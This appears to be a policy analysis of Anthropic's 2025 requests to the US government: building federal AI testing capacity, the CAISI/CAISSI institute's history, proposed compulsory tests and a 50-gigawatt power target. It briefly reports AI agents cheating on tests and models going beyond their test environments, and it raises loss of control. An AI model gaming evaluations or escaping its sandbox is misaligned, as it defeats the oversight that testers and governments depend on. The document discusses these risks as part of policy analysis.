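- keep the AI Safety Institute, a small office in the Commerce Department, and build on the voluntary testing agreements it had signed with Anthropic and other US companies;
- have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's standards agency, work with security agencies and AI developers on national security tests for powerful models and a set procedure for running them;
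- make sure the government has the classified cloud and on-site computers that thorough tests need;
- build a team with both national security knowledge and technical skill in AI, to look for weaknesses and assess models already in use.

Such tests measure whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks or do similar damage. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that estimated the cost of government testing in 2026, points out that a model's score depends on the software around it, so testers have to experiment to find the setup that brings out the model's full ability. They then read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to check whether it really solved a problem, found the answer by brute force or failed because the question was flawed.

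Testers need the classified computers Anthropic requested because some of the information they work with is secret. Judging whether an answer would help a weapon maker requires knowing which steps are hard and which details governments keep secret, and those details can't go on an ordinary commercial server.

### Why begin before there is proof

Anthropic's argument has four premises, and it left the last one unstated:

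1. AI models will advance dramatically over the next "2-4 years", especially in abilities relevant to biological weapons and cyberattacks.
2. If there is evidence that AI systems pose critical national security risks, the law should require developers to test for them.
3. The government can't judge whether that evidence exists until it can produce and weigh such evidence itself.
4. Building this ability takes years.

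So the government should begin before anyone has proved the danger.

The first premise gives a window of March 2027 to March 2029, much wider than the six months in the web announcement. The window doesn't depend on powerful AI, because a model could be very good at breaking into computers without matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines.

In the spring of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems, browsers and other software, according to Anthropic's *Policy*, a page that sets out the company's positions. This was months before the earliest date in Anthropic's forecast, and powerful AI had not clearly arrived. Even someone who thought the forecast was wrong by a decade would have had good reason to want the government to test AI models.

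The third premise is more open to dispute, since companies can test models too. But a company has a stake in the result, whether it tests its own models or its competitors', and it usually lacks the secret knowledge required for weapons-related tests. A government that relies on companies' results has to take them on trust.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of proposals published in June 2026, says that stockpiles and disease surveillance "take years to build and cannot be stood up in a crisis". Building the capacity to test AI models is probably quicker than building a stockpile, but it is still slow, because the government has to hire AI researchers on government pay and get them security clearances.

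### What Claude and DeepSeek could show

Anthropic offered officials two pieces of evidence in 2025. The first was that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then its newest model, showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to support aspects of biological weapons development. The company found this in its own tests and checked it in voluntary exercises with the American and British institutes. But the submission included no scores, so readers couldn't tell how large the improvements were or how close the model was to giving real help.

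The other evidence concerned R1, a model DeepSeek had released for anyone to download. R1 answered most of Anthropic's questions about making biological weapons, even when the wording made a malicious purpose obvious. Anthropic still judged that R1 lacked abilities directly relevant to national security.

A model is dangerous in this way only if it can provide information that would really help an attacker and does not refuse to do so. R1 did not refuse, but its information was not useful enough, while Claude's was improving. Together, these findings suggest that a future model might meet both conditions. If its developer released it for download, as DeepSeek did with R1, nobody could recall the copies. That is a good reason to watch the trend closely, but it falls well short of the critical risk that would justify compulsory tests, and Anthropic did not claim otherwise.

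In its July 2025 statement on the government's AI Action Plan, Anthropic reported that it had launched Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a precaution.

### Paying for an option

In June 2026, Amodei wrote that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had mostly asked for policies that "preserve optionality" or give the world a better view of what is coming. His examples were transparency laws, chip controls and data on jobs, but the description fits testing at least as well. Paying for a testing office now lets the government tell quickly whether a new model is dangerous, so that it can act later if it needs to.

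Suppose a working office takes two years to build and costs $84 million a year, which is the Institute for Progress's cost estimate for a fully equipped one. The government can start building it in March 2025 or wait until a dangerous model shows that the office is needed.

| Dangerous model arrives | Start in March 2025 | Wait for proof | Extra cost of starting in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | Ready just in time | Ready in March 2029, two years late | 2 years, or $168 million |
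| March 2032 | Ready five years early | Ready in March 2034, two years late | 7 years, or $588 million |

A government that waits is two years late in both cases. The arrival date changes only the cost of avoiding that delay, which is three and a half times as high if the model arrives in 2032.

Whether the office is worth that cost depends on how much harm it would prevent. If two years without tests would lead to a $10 billion loss, spending $168 million makes sense if the office has at least a 1.7 percent chance of preventing it. At $588 million, the chance would have to be at least 5.9 percent. The $10 billion figure is invented, but a serious attack with a biological weapon could cost far more, so starting early would still be easily justified if the forecast were off by five years.

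The example assumes that a government waits for proof, but it could wait for a warning instead. If warnings reliably came two years ahead, it would lose no time by doing so. The biological evidence in 2025 was arguably such a warning, but the warning in cybersecurity was shorter. The Institute for Progress counts "over a year of warning" before Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, less than the two years assumed here. Even an office begun in March 2025 would have been only about half built when Mythos Preview appeared.

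### Tests that go out of date and access that can end

One objection is that tests written early may measure the wrong things. By spring 2026, METR's tasks could barely measure Mythos Preview, so the Institute for Progress seems optimistic in expecting a good set of tests to last many years before it needs major changes. AI agents can also cheat on tests, and the government's own testers have published research on this problem.

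The list of risks to test for also goes out of date. In its 2025 section on testing, Anthropic named biological weapons and cyberattacks. By June 2026 it also wanted tests for loss of control of AI systems and for AI that automates research and development. Its 2025 evidence was all about biology, but the first emergency was about hacking, so an office that had spent its first year writing questions about viruses would have been little help.

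This is a reason to spend more on staff than on test questions. A team that can write a biology test can learn to write one for loss of control, and it keeps its security clearances and its contacts at the AI companies. In the 2032 case, the team would still be useful, though most of the tests written by 2027 would probably be worthless by the time they were needed.

Access is a harder problem because the agreements that Anthropic wanted to build on are voluntary. A company can stop sharing its unreleased models at any time, perhaps when it expects an embarrassing result. Testers can download a model like R1 without anyone's permission, so the government can test foreign open models more easily than the strongest American ones. Anthropic still submitted its models to the American and British testers before release in 2026. This shows that voluntary access can last when a company is willing,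 but it is little evidence of what an unwilling company would do.

The last objection is that large companies bear the costs of regulation more easily than small ones. This applies to the compulsory tests Anthropic proposed in 2026, but not to its four requests of 2025, because taxpayers would have paid for nearly all of the work those requests involved.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

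When Anthropic asked the government in March 2025 to keep the institute, which the Biden administration had created in November 2023, people outside government had feared deep cuts to it for weeks. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Fortune (2025) that closing the institute would do nothing to make American AI companies more competitive.

The Trump administration kept the US AI Safety Institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Mitchell reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". But the center stayed inside NIST and was to be industry's main government contact for testing. MacKenzie, in *Commerce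 Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, took this to mean that the core mission would continue.

A month later, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended giving the center much of the work that Anthropic had asked for. CAISI would lead evaluations of leading models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers. It would also recruit top AI researchers and work with the security agencies to build and update the tests. The plan came with no money for this work.

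By March 2026 the center's emphasis had changed. NIST (2026) listed the center's five focus areas as spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Tests for dangerous abilities could fit under secure deployment, but NIST did not name them in any of the five.

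The government was largely unprepared when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out, according to the Institute for Progress. The White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank heads to an impromptu meeting. Weeks after the release of Mythos Preview, the agency that defends the country's critical infrastructure against cyberattacks still had no access to it.

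The center was poorly equipped to help. In April, officials hired a former Anthropic researcher as its director and fired that person within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since then. In June, officials told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while they carried out a new executive order on AI, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

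That order led to a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models. CBS News reported in September 2026 that officials had finalized the framework in August but not released it (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The Federation of American Scientists called for a stronger order in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), arguing that people shouldn't have to accept what AI produces purely on "institutional faith".

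By November the center had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, cites two former officials who said the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared officials might soften findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the center more attention and money.

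The halt in publication weakens Anthropic's argument more than the name changes do. Secret results can still help an intelligence agency, but Anthropic wanted the government to gather evidence to decide whether to make tests mandatory. That decision is largely up to Congress, and its members were asking in August why the reports had stopped.

Congress has been friendlier to the center than the White House has. Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote in June that the ability to evaluate advanced AI would only become more critical. The same month, a House committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would write the center into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. Obernolte also offered an amendment to raise the center's funding to $100 million, but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know what the center would need. The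 committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the amendment, according to the government technology news site FedScoop.

A broader draft bill by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would also have authorized $100 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the bill's provision overriding state laws alienated most Democrats and left it almost no chance of passing in that Congress. Congress also has to appropriate authorized money separately before it can be spent.

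### Compulsory tests and the power to block

In June 2026 Amodei argued that the risks were "clearly here" and that there was now enough evidence to justify binding rules modeled on aviation. An airline can't fly a new type of plane until it passes technical tests, and he wanted the most advanced AI models to face similar tests, with a model's release blocked or reversed if it failed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described the proposal as far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

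Anthropic worked out the details in its framework. The rules would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Within six months of the law's passage, such a developer would have to:

- test its models for the four risks and publish a summary of the results;
- publish a report on its overall level of risk at least every six months;
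- regularly bring in an independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted report and the most capable models and then publish a review.

Anthropic applied the six-month deadline only to the independent evaluator. That is a short time, given that the company also wrote that no mature system of independent evaluators exists yet. If the government had built its own testing office from 2025, it could have done some of the testing or at least judged the private evaluators. In 2026, Anthropic still hoped that a government agency would eventually be able to do all of the testing.

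A developer choosing its own evaluator will be tempted to choose a lenient one. Anthropic suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. It also suggested licenses for evaluators and a shared fund to pay them.

Amodei was firmer about blocking models than his company was. Anthropic agreed that there should be some way to "block or deter" dangerous ones, but offered policymakers several methods. An agency might fine a developer, ban it from releasing more models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, the law might allow the agency to act only through the courts, or only when a developer had broken specific rules or an assessment had found a significant risk of catastrophe. Under the second safeguard, the agency could not act on its own judgment of the danger and, unless a rule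 had been broken, would have to rely on the evaluator's.

Eight days earlier, OpenAI had published a proposal in which the evaluator could not block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats this as the sharpest difference between the two companies. It also notes that most of what OpenAI's system would need, including institutions to assess models, does not exist yet. Anthropic's plan has the same gap, and the consequences would be greater because a bad test could keep a safe model off the market or let a dangerous one through.

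The size limits address part of the objection about compliance costs because they exempt startups, but they don't help a developer just above the limit. A compliance cost of $20 million a year would be 4 percent of revenue for a company earning $500 million a year, and 0.2 percent for Anthropic, which was earning $10 billion a year at the start of 2026.

They also leave out some dangerous models. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 4 each year, as Amodei guessed in 2025, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in June 2026 would take only 10^25 by about February 2028. Anthropic anticipated this and suggested switching to a threshold based on what models can do. But DeepSeek might not have met either financial limit in early 2025, and an American agency would have little power over a Chinese company anyway. The government would still need its own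 testers for models like DeepSeek's, which Anthropic had used to make its case in 2025.

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws.

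The critics had a point. In June, Anthropic had mentioned imminent risk as a reason to let an agency act before a court ruled, but the bill made it a condition for blocking a model at all. That condition is hard to meet. "Concerning improvements" like those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet would fall far short of it, and a government without good tests of its own would struggle to bring a case.

Anthropic could defend the bill's weaker powers, because it had said in June that lawmakers might begin with a lighter system. The override of state laws is harder to defend, because the company had written that Congress should override such laws only with a federal system at least as strict as the strongest measures in its framework, and the bill did not meet that standard. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. By November, Amodei was asking for more, including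 evaluators stationed inside AI companies.

### The White House accord

The administration chose to rely on the companies. On September 29, 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which takes its name from the president's preferred term for AI. Mascellino, in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), describes four layers of protection. Each company that develops advanced models should have:

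- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an outside auditor or evaluator who checks them independently;
- a committee of independent board members who receive the reports and make sure that problems get fixed.

The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop models from breaking into other systems. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all recently disclosed cases in which a model went beyond its test environment.

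The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. It had no deadlines until early December, when the companies agreed to some. By December 31, each company is to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for the controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of its board committee. Stan, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026), points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

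The accord gives the companies some of what Anthropic proposed in June, sooner than any law could have. But its auditor is a weak substitute for the evaluator in that proposal. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, whereas the evaluator would publish a review that included any disagreements with the company. The accord does not increase the government's ability to test models, and as of November the administration had not said how it would check that the companies kept their promises.

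### How much of the capacity exists

The government has kept the center that Anthropic wanted it to keep, and the center still tests models. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that in October the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of tests for chemical risks and the first from its partnership with the center. So some national security tests exist, and the unpublished August framework may contain the standard procedure that Anthropic asked for. It is hard to tell from outside whether the testers have enough classified computers.

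The team is too small. The center receives $10 million a year from Congress, and a temporary loan from a government technology fund brought this to about $15 million in the 2026 fiscal year. The Institute for Progress puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000, so $15 million would pay for about 43 people, with nothing left for computers. The institute estimates that the center would need $26 million a year to do a limited version of its job and $84 million to do all of it. The administration requested $27 million for 2027, but wrote the request before Mythos Preview appeared.

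By that measure the center has between an eighth and a fifth of the money it needs. Its British counterpart has about eight times the center's regular budget, although Britain has a much smaller economy and far fewer leading AI companies. If the United States spent the same share of its government budget on testing as Britain does, the center would get $850 million a year.

Funding is also the easiest problem to fix, since even $84 million is about the price of one F-35 fighter jet. A permanent director, steady access to unreleased models and permission to publish all require political decisions, and the administration has so far decided against them. If it changed course now and the work took two years, the government would be ready in December 2028, three months before the end of the window Anthropic gave it in 2025.

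## Fifty gigawatts of new power by 2027

Of everything Anthropic asked for in March 2025, only the energy request had a deadline. The company wanted a national target of 50 additional gigawatts of power for the AI industry by 2027, the same year by which it thought powerful AI could exist. To reach the target, Anthropic suggested that the government:

- speed up federal permit reviews, with enforced time limits and better coordination between agencies;
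- approve transmission lines faster, so that new power plants could supply new data centers;
- work with state and local governments to make their permits less of a burden;
- consider putting existing federal funds into important energy projects;
- look for federal land where data centers and power plants could stand side by side.

Private companies would still do most of the building.

### Four percent of capacity, ten percent of electricity

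American power plants can generate about 1,300 gigawatts at once, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a paper by EPRI, the power industry's research institute, and Epoch AI. Fifty gigawatts is about 4 percent of that capacity, but it would be a larger share of the electricity generated over a year, because data centers run day and night and most power plants don't. Data centers drawing fifty gigawatts all year would use 438 terawatt-hours (billions of kilowatt-hours), about 10 percent of what the federal Energy Information Administration (EIA) reports that large US plants generated in 2025.

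The United States appears to build 50 gigawatts of generating capacity in a year. Developers added 53 gigawatts in 2025, the most since 2002, and planned a record 86 for 2026, according to EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). Such plans tend to be optimistic. In August 2025, developers still expected to add 64 gigawatts that year, according to EIA's *U.S. developers report half of new electric generating capacity will come from solar* (2025). If they fall short by the same proportion in 2026, they will add about 71 gigawatts.

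Most of the new capacity also can't run around the clock. The 2026 plan is for 43 gigawatts of solar, 24 of batteries, 12 of wind and only 6 of natural gas. Over a year, a solar farm averages roughly a quarter of its rated output and a wind farm about a third, while batteries only store electricity. On those assumptions, the whole plan would supply about 21 gigawatts continuously. Meeting Anthropic's target from new plants alone would take more than two years of construction at this record pace, even if no one else used any of the new power.

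Existing plants could supply much of the rest, because utilities build for the few hours a year when demand peaks. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, gives an estimate that the grid would have 76 gigawatts to spare if data centers partly shut down at peak times, which would cut their yearly consumption by just 0.25 percent. He adds that data centers would already be doing this if it were easy.

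### Where five gigawatts came from

Anthropic based the fifty-gigawatt target on its forecast that training a single leading model would take five gigawatts. It multiplied that figure across several developers and added the power needed to run the finished models. It also assumed that the computing clusters should be in the United States for security reasons, and that slow permits were a main obstacle to building them there.

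The forecast fits Amodei's expectation at the time that AI smarter than almost all humans would need "millions of chips". EPRI counts about 1,500 watts for each H100, which includes the chip's own 700 watts plus the server, cooling and other equipment. At that rate, five gigawatts would run 3.3 million H100s. Epoch AI uses a higher total, 2.5 times the chip's own power, based on newer equipment, which would give 2.9 million.

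Training has used far less than five gigawatts. Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took under 10^26 operations. The 32,000 H100s that could do 10^26 operations in 90 days would draw about 48 megawatts, one-hundredth of five gigawatts. The outside guess for Anthropic's next model is 1.5 × 10^27 operations, which implies about 720 megawatts on H100s and less on newer chips, which do more work per watt.

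Outside forecasters expected slower growth than Anthropic did. In August 2025, EPRI estimated that the largest training runs used 100 to 150 megawatts and that their power demand was growing 2.2-fold a year. Starting from 150 megawatts, that growth rate would give about 0.7 gigawatts in 2027, a seventh of Anthropic's figure. EPRI itself forecast one to two gigawatts by 2028 and more than four by 2030.

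Five gigawatts is a much better estimate of the power a leading developer uses for all its work. Ostrovsky reports that final training runs accounted for less than a quarter of research computing at the three companies Epoch AI examined. OpenAI probably had two to three million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which would draw 3 to 4.5 gigawatts if they were all H100s. Anthropic's total of 50 gigawatts is therefore easier to defend than the reason it gave.

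### A deadline that moved

Four months after the submission, Anthropic published a longer paper on energy, *Build AI in America* (2025), in which the dates for both main power forecasts were a year later. It projected that a single training run would use two gigawatts in 2027 and five in 2028, and that the American AI industry would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028. By February 2026, Anthropic was writing that the industry would need 50 gigawatts "over the next several years".

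| Date | Power for one training run | Power for the US AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | About 5 gigawatts by 2027 | 50 additional gigawatts by 2027 |
| July 2025 | 2 gigawatts in 2027, 5 in 2028 | At least 50 gigawatts in total by 2028 |
| February 2026 | "Gigawatts", soon | At least 50 gigawatts, no year given |

The July target was also slightly smaller, since it counted capacity that already existed. EPRI estimated this at about five gigawatts in 2025.

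Anthropic gave a fuller calculation in July. If a handful of companies each needed five gigawatts for training, the total would be 20 to 25 gigawatts, and many experts expected running the models to take at least as much. Anthropic compared the total with outside forecasts, including one by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, of 117 gigawatts for AI worldwide in 2028. The United States had almost half of the world's data-center power use, so 50 gigawatts was a cautious estimate of its share. The March target was not cautious, because it was for 2027, when RAND forecast only 68 gigawatts worldwide, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Anthropic's 50 new American gigawatts would have been nearly three-quarters of that.

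Anthropic's figures for construction times also suggest that the 2027 target was never realistic. Anthropic expected a gigawatt-scale data center to take up to two years to build once it had nearly all of its permits. A site opening by the end of 2027 might therefore have needed those permits by the end of 2025, less than ten months after the submission. Connecting a new power plant to the grid typically took another four to six years.

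Anthropic pushed back its energy target but not its forecast for powerful AI. In February 2026, Amodei still stood by his hunch of "2026, maybe 2027". If his company expected the first five-gigawatt training run in 2028, he can't have thought that powerful AI required one. The two dates were already hard to reconcile in March 2025, because a cluster that opened in 2027 could not train a model that appeared in late 2026. The new power would have been useful mainly for running powerful AI and training its successors.

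### Permits and the threat of building abroad

In its July paper, Anthropic blamed permits for slow construction because a data center, the plant that powers it and the line between them each need approvals from several levels of government, and a delay to any one of them can hold up the whole project. American companies built 55 miles of high-voltage lines in 2023, compared with an average of 1,700 miles a year from 2010 to 2014. China added about ten times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2024.

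Anthropic's main remedy was for developers to build on federal land, where they avoid state and local zoning but need a federal environmental review. The White House can speed up that review, for example by having officials study the general effects of data centers before anyone has chosen a site. Anthropic also wanted utilities to cut the wait for a grid connection to two or three years, for instance by moving customers up the queue if they agreed to use less power on days of peak demand. As a last resort, the president might make utilities connect a site under the Defense Production Act, a law that can give priority to national defense needs.

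Permits are part of the problem, but faster environmental reviews would not speed up equipment deliveries or add electricians. Anthropic noted that American makers of transformers and circuit breakers could take about three years to deliver, and that electricians were scarce.

Developers have also bypassed the grid by burning natural gas on site. xAI, the maker of Grok, brought a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days this way. Ostrovsky expects supply to keep up with demand, because electricity costs little compared with chips and anyone who can afford the chips can probably pay for the power. But University of Tennessee researchers found that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, spiked in parts of Memphis after xAI installed its gas turbines.

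The security argument was that developers short of power might move abroad. Anthropic warned that authoritarian governments were already offering American companies cheap energy, and that a model trained or stored in such a country could be stolen or held hostage. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) confirms that Gulf states are promoting their energy and capital to developers. But it also reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, and that American projects move faster than those in most other countries.

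A developer that can't find five gigawatts at a single domestic site can divide the training between several. Epoch AI notes that Google DeepMind has already trained models across more than one campus. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* describes a design for a ten-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometers. Anthropic's March wording, "networked computing clusters", allowed for this. The security argument is stronger for the national total than for any single site, because dividing the work would not help if the whole country ran short of power.

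### What developers had built by November 2026

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts first the site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, whose computing equipment can draw an estimated 1,037 megawatts. xAI's Colossus 2 follows with 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, with 824. Cooling adds about a fifth to the power used at Amazon's sites, so New Carlisle needs roughly 1.2 gigawatts in all, about a quarter of the five gigawatts that Anthropic had forecast for one training run. Epoch AI expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 percent of the time, and even an error that large would leave New Carlisle far below five gigawatts.

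No site that Epoch AI tracks will reach five gigawatts by 2028 either. The largest planned one, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should have about 2,263 megawatts of computing equipment when it is finished in 2028. The five largest planned sites add up to 9.1 gigawatts, which is not enough for two of the five-gigawatt training runs that Anthropic had in mind. Developers could still start a larger site and open it in 2028, since Epoch AI's *AI data centers* notes that the largest sites are going from empty land to operation in under two years.

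The national total is harder to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts at full power. If between half and three-quarters of them were in the United States, the American share was 15 to 22 gigawatts. If that share doubled every year, it would reach at least 60 gigawatts by the end of 2027 and meet even the March target.

Forecasts of electricity use point to a much smaller increase. The EIA expects total US consumption to grow by 2.2 percent in 2026 and 1.6 percent in 2027, according to Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026). Applied to the electricity generated in 2025, those rates add about 19 gigawatts running around the clock, for every new use in the country. Some of the difference arises because chips rarely draw their full rated power and companies have not yet installed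 every chip they have bought. Some turbines at data centers may also be missing from the statistics. But these reasons would have to explain a very large gap, so the industry will probably fall short of adding 50 gigawatts by the end of 2027.

US data centers' demand for power may grow by 50 gigawatts by around 2030. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) projects that data centers of all kinds will use 9 to 17 percent of US electricity that year, compared with 4 to 5 percent now. EPRI expects them to use 380 to 790 terawatt-hours, or an average of 43 to 90 gigawatts, compared with about 21 in 2024. An increase of 50 gigawatts would bring the average to about 71, which is well within that range.

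### Electricity bills

Data centers can raise other customers' electricity bills. A utility may have to build lines and substations for a data center and spread the cost over all its customers, and the extra demand can push up the market price of electricity. But if the grid has spare capacity, a data center can lower other customers' bills by helping to pay for existing equipment.

Until recently, the second effect may have been larger. Ostrovsky cites a 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which found that states where electricity demand grew tended to have lower average prices. Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, which all have many data centers, often had smaller price increases than the country as a whole between 2020 and 2025.

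In early 2026, wholesale electricity prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76 percent higher than a year before. An independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centers, so without them prices might still have risen by 57 percent. Some analysts instead blame the regional grid operator's faulty demand forecasts. They point out that prices rose much less in Texas, which also has many new data centers but relies less on forecasts to set prices.

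The region may now be short of power. PJM, the grid operator for much of it, holds auctions in which it pays power plants years ahead to be available. Its auction for 2028 and 2029 fell 6,831 megawatts short of what it needs for a reliable supply, according to EconoTimes (2026). If the region is short, connecting more data centers quickly would raise bills unless new power plants opened just as quickly.

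According to TechBriefly (2026), Anthropic responded to these worries in February 2026 by promising to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centers require, including any share that other customers would normally cover. It also said it would try to bring enough new generation online to match its needs. Until that generation exists, Anthropic said it would work with utilities and outside experts to estimate how much its demand has raised prices, and cover the difference.

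The pledge is generous, but part of it will be hard to carry out. Experts can't agree on how much data centers as a whole have raised prices in the mid-Atlantic, so they will struggle to calculate one company's share. The pledge also covers only sites that Anthropic develops for its own work, alone or with partners. Where it leases space in existing data centers, Anthropic is only "exploring further ways" to deal with the effect on prices. The pledge does not bind Anthropic's competitors, who would use most of the 50 gigawatts.

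### The November votes

On November 3, 2026, voters sided against data centers in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted in ten states, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents worried about utility bills, water and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

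In June, Amodei had called public hostility to data centers "largely a symbol or outlet for broader economic anxieties about AI", while agreeing that AI companies should pay for any rise in electricity prices. He may be partly right, but the residents of Memphis had a concrete complaint. If he is right, covering higher electricity costs won't win many people over, because it doesn't address their fear of losing their jobs to AI.

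The votes are a serious problem for Anthropic's request that Washington work with state and local governments to make permits easier to get, because local officials now have a strong reason to make them harder to get. Anthropic presented building on federal land as a way to save time by avoiding local zoning, and advised choosing sites that would disturb few people. But after November, using federal land in a county whose voters had just rejected data centers would look like a way to overrule them.

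### Demand without powerful AI

Companies may also be building more than customers will pay for. The four largest cloud companies spent $413 billion on capital projects in 2025, 84 percent more than the year before, and Quartz (2026) gives projections of $600 billion to $700 billion for 2026. In June, Epoch AI found that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. To increase spending beyond that point, they would need to use savings or raise money from outside investors. Anthropic has also made large commitments, including a $50 billion plan for data centers in Texas, New York and elsewhere, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025).

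If demand falls short, shareholders and lenders will take most of the losses, but Anthropic's proposals would expose taxpayers as well. In July 2025 it noted that makers of transformers and circuit breakers were wary of expanding because AI's demand for power might not last. It proposed that the government guarantee their loans and promise to buy their equipment if prices fell too low. This would get more transformers built, but taxpayers would share the losses if the manufacturers' doubts proved right.

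Supporters of the target can rightly reply that people will use AI whether or not it ever matches a Nobel laureate, and that running models takes power, but ordinary chatbots need little of it. Ostrovsky puts a 100-word message to a free chatbot at about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy spent on developing the model. ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026. If each of them sent ten such messages a day, they would need an average of only 0.25 gigawatts. Using 50 gigawatts would take two trillion messages a day, or about 250 for every person on Earth.

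The demand would have to come mostly from AI agents, which read far more, work much longer and use substantially more energy than chatbots. Companies already pay for agents that write software, and they could buy many more without any model reaching Anthropic's definition of powerful AI. Building fifty gigawatts could therefore make sense even if the forecast is wrong, provided that agents spread well beyond programming.

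## From preparing for the date to asking for a slower pace

In March 2025 Anthropic asked the US government to prepare for powerful AI. It asked for new power plants, better tests and surveys of the job market, which might help the country cope with the technology but wouldn't slow American companies down. It wanted to slow only China's progress, through chip controls. In September 2026 Amodei asked for rules and agreements that would also slow American companies, including his own.

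### What Amodei ruled out in January

Eight months earlier, Amodei had written in *The Adolescence of Technology* that "stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe, data plus raw computation, was so simple that if one company held back, others would build powerful AI nearly as fast. If all the companies in democratic countries slowed down, he thought authoritarian countries would carry on. He could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop, or enforce a deal if they agreed to one.

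He did see a path to "a slight moderation", in which democracies would use some of the lead they gained from chip controls to build AI more carefully. He also thought governments might eventually need to do much more, but only with stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" than they had then.

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz complained that Amodei had not even suggested building the capacity to slow down in case governments ever needed it. He quoted another critic, Harlan Stewart, who accused Anthropic of reversing the burden of proof. In 2023 the company had written that people should act as if the pessimists might be right until there was enough evidence that they were wrong, but now Amodei wanted evidence of danger first. Stewart's accusation is a little unfair, because Amodei was discussing laws that would bind everyone, and a company can reasonably hold itself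 to a stricter standard, though Amodei wasn't offering to slow Anthropic down either.

### What had changed by September

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, 2026, four days after researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic. Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, quotes his accusation that both companies were "gambling with our lives".

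Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that progress had sped up since the summer, as AI did more of the work of building AI. Left unchecked, this recursive self-improvement could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

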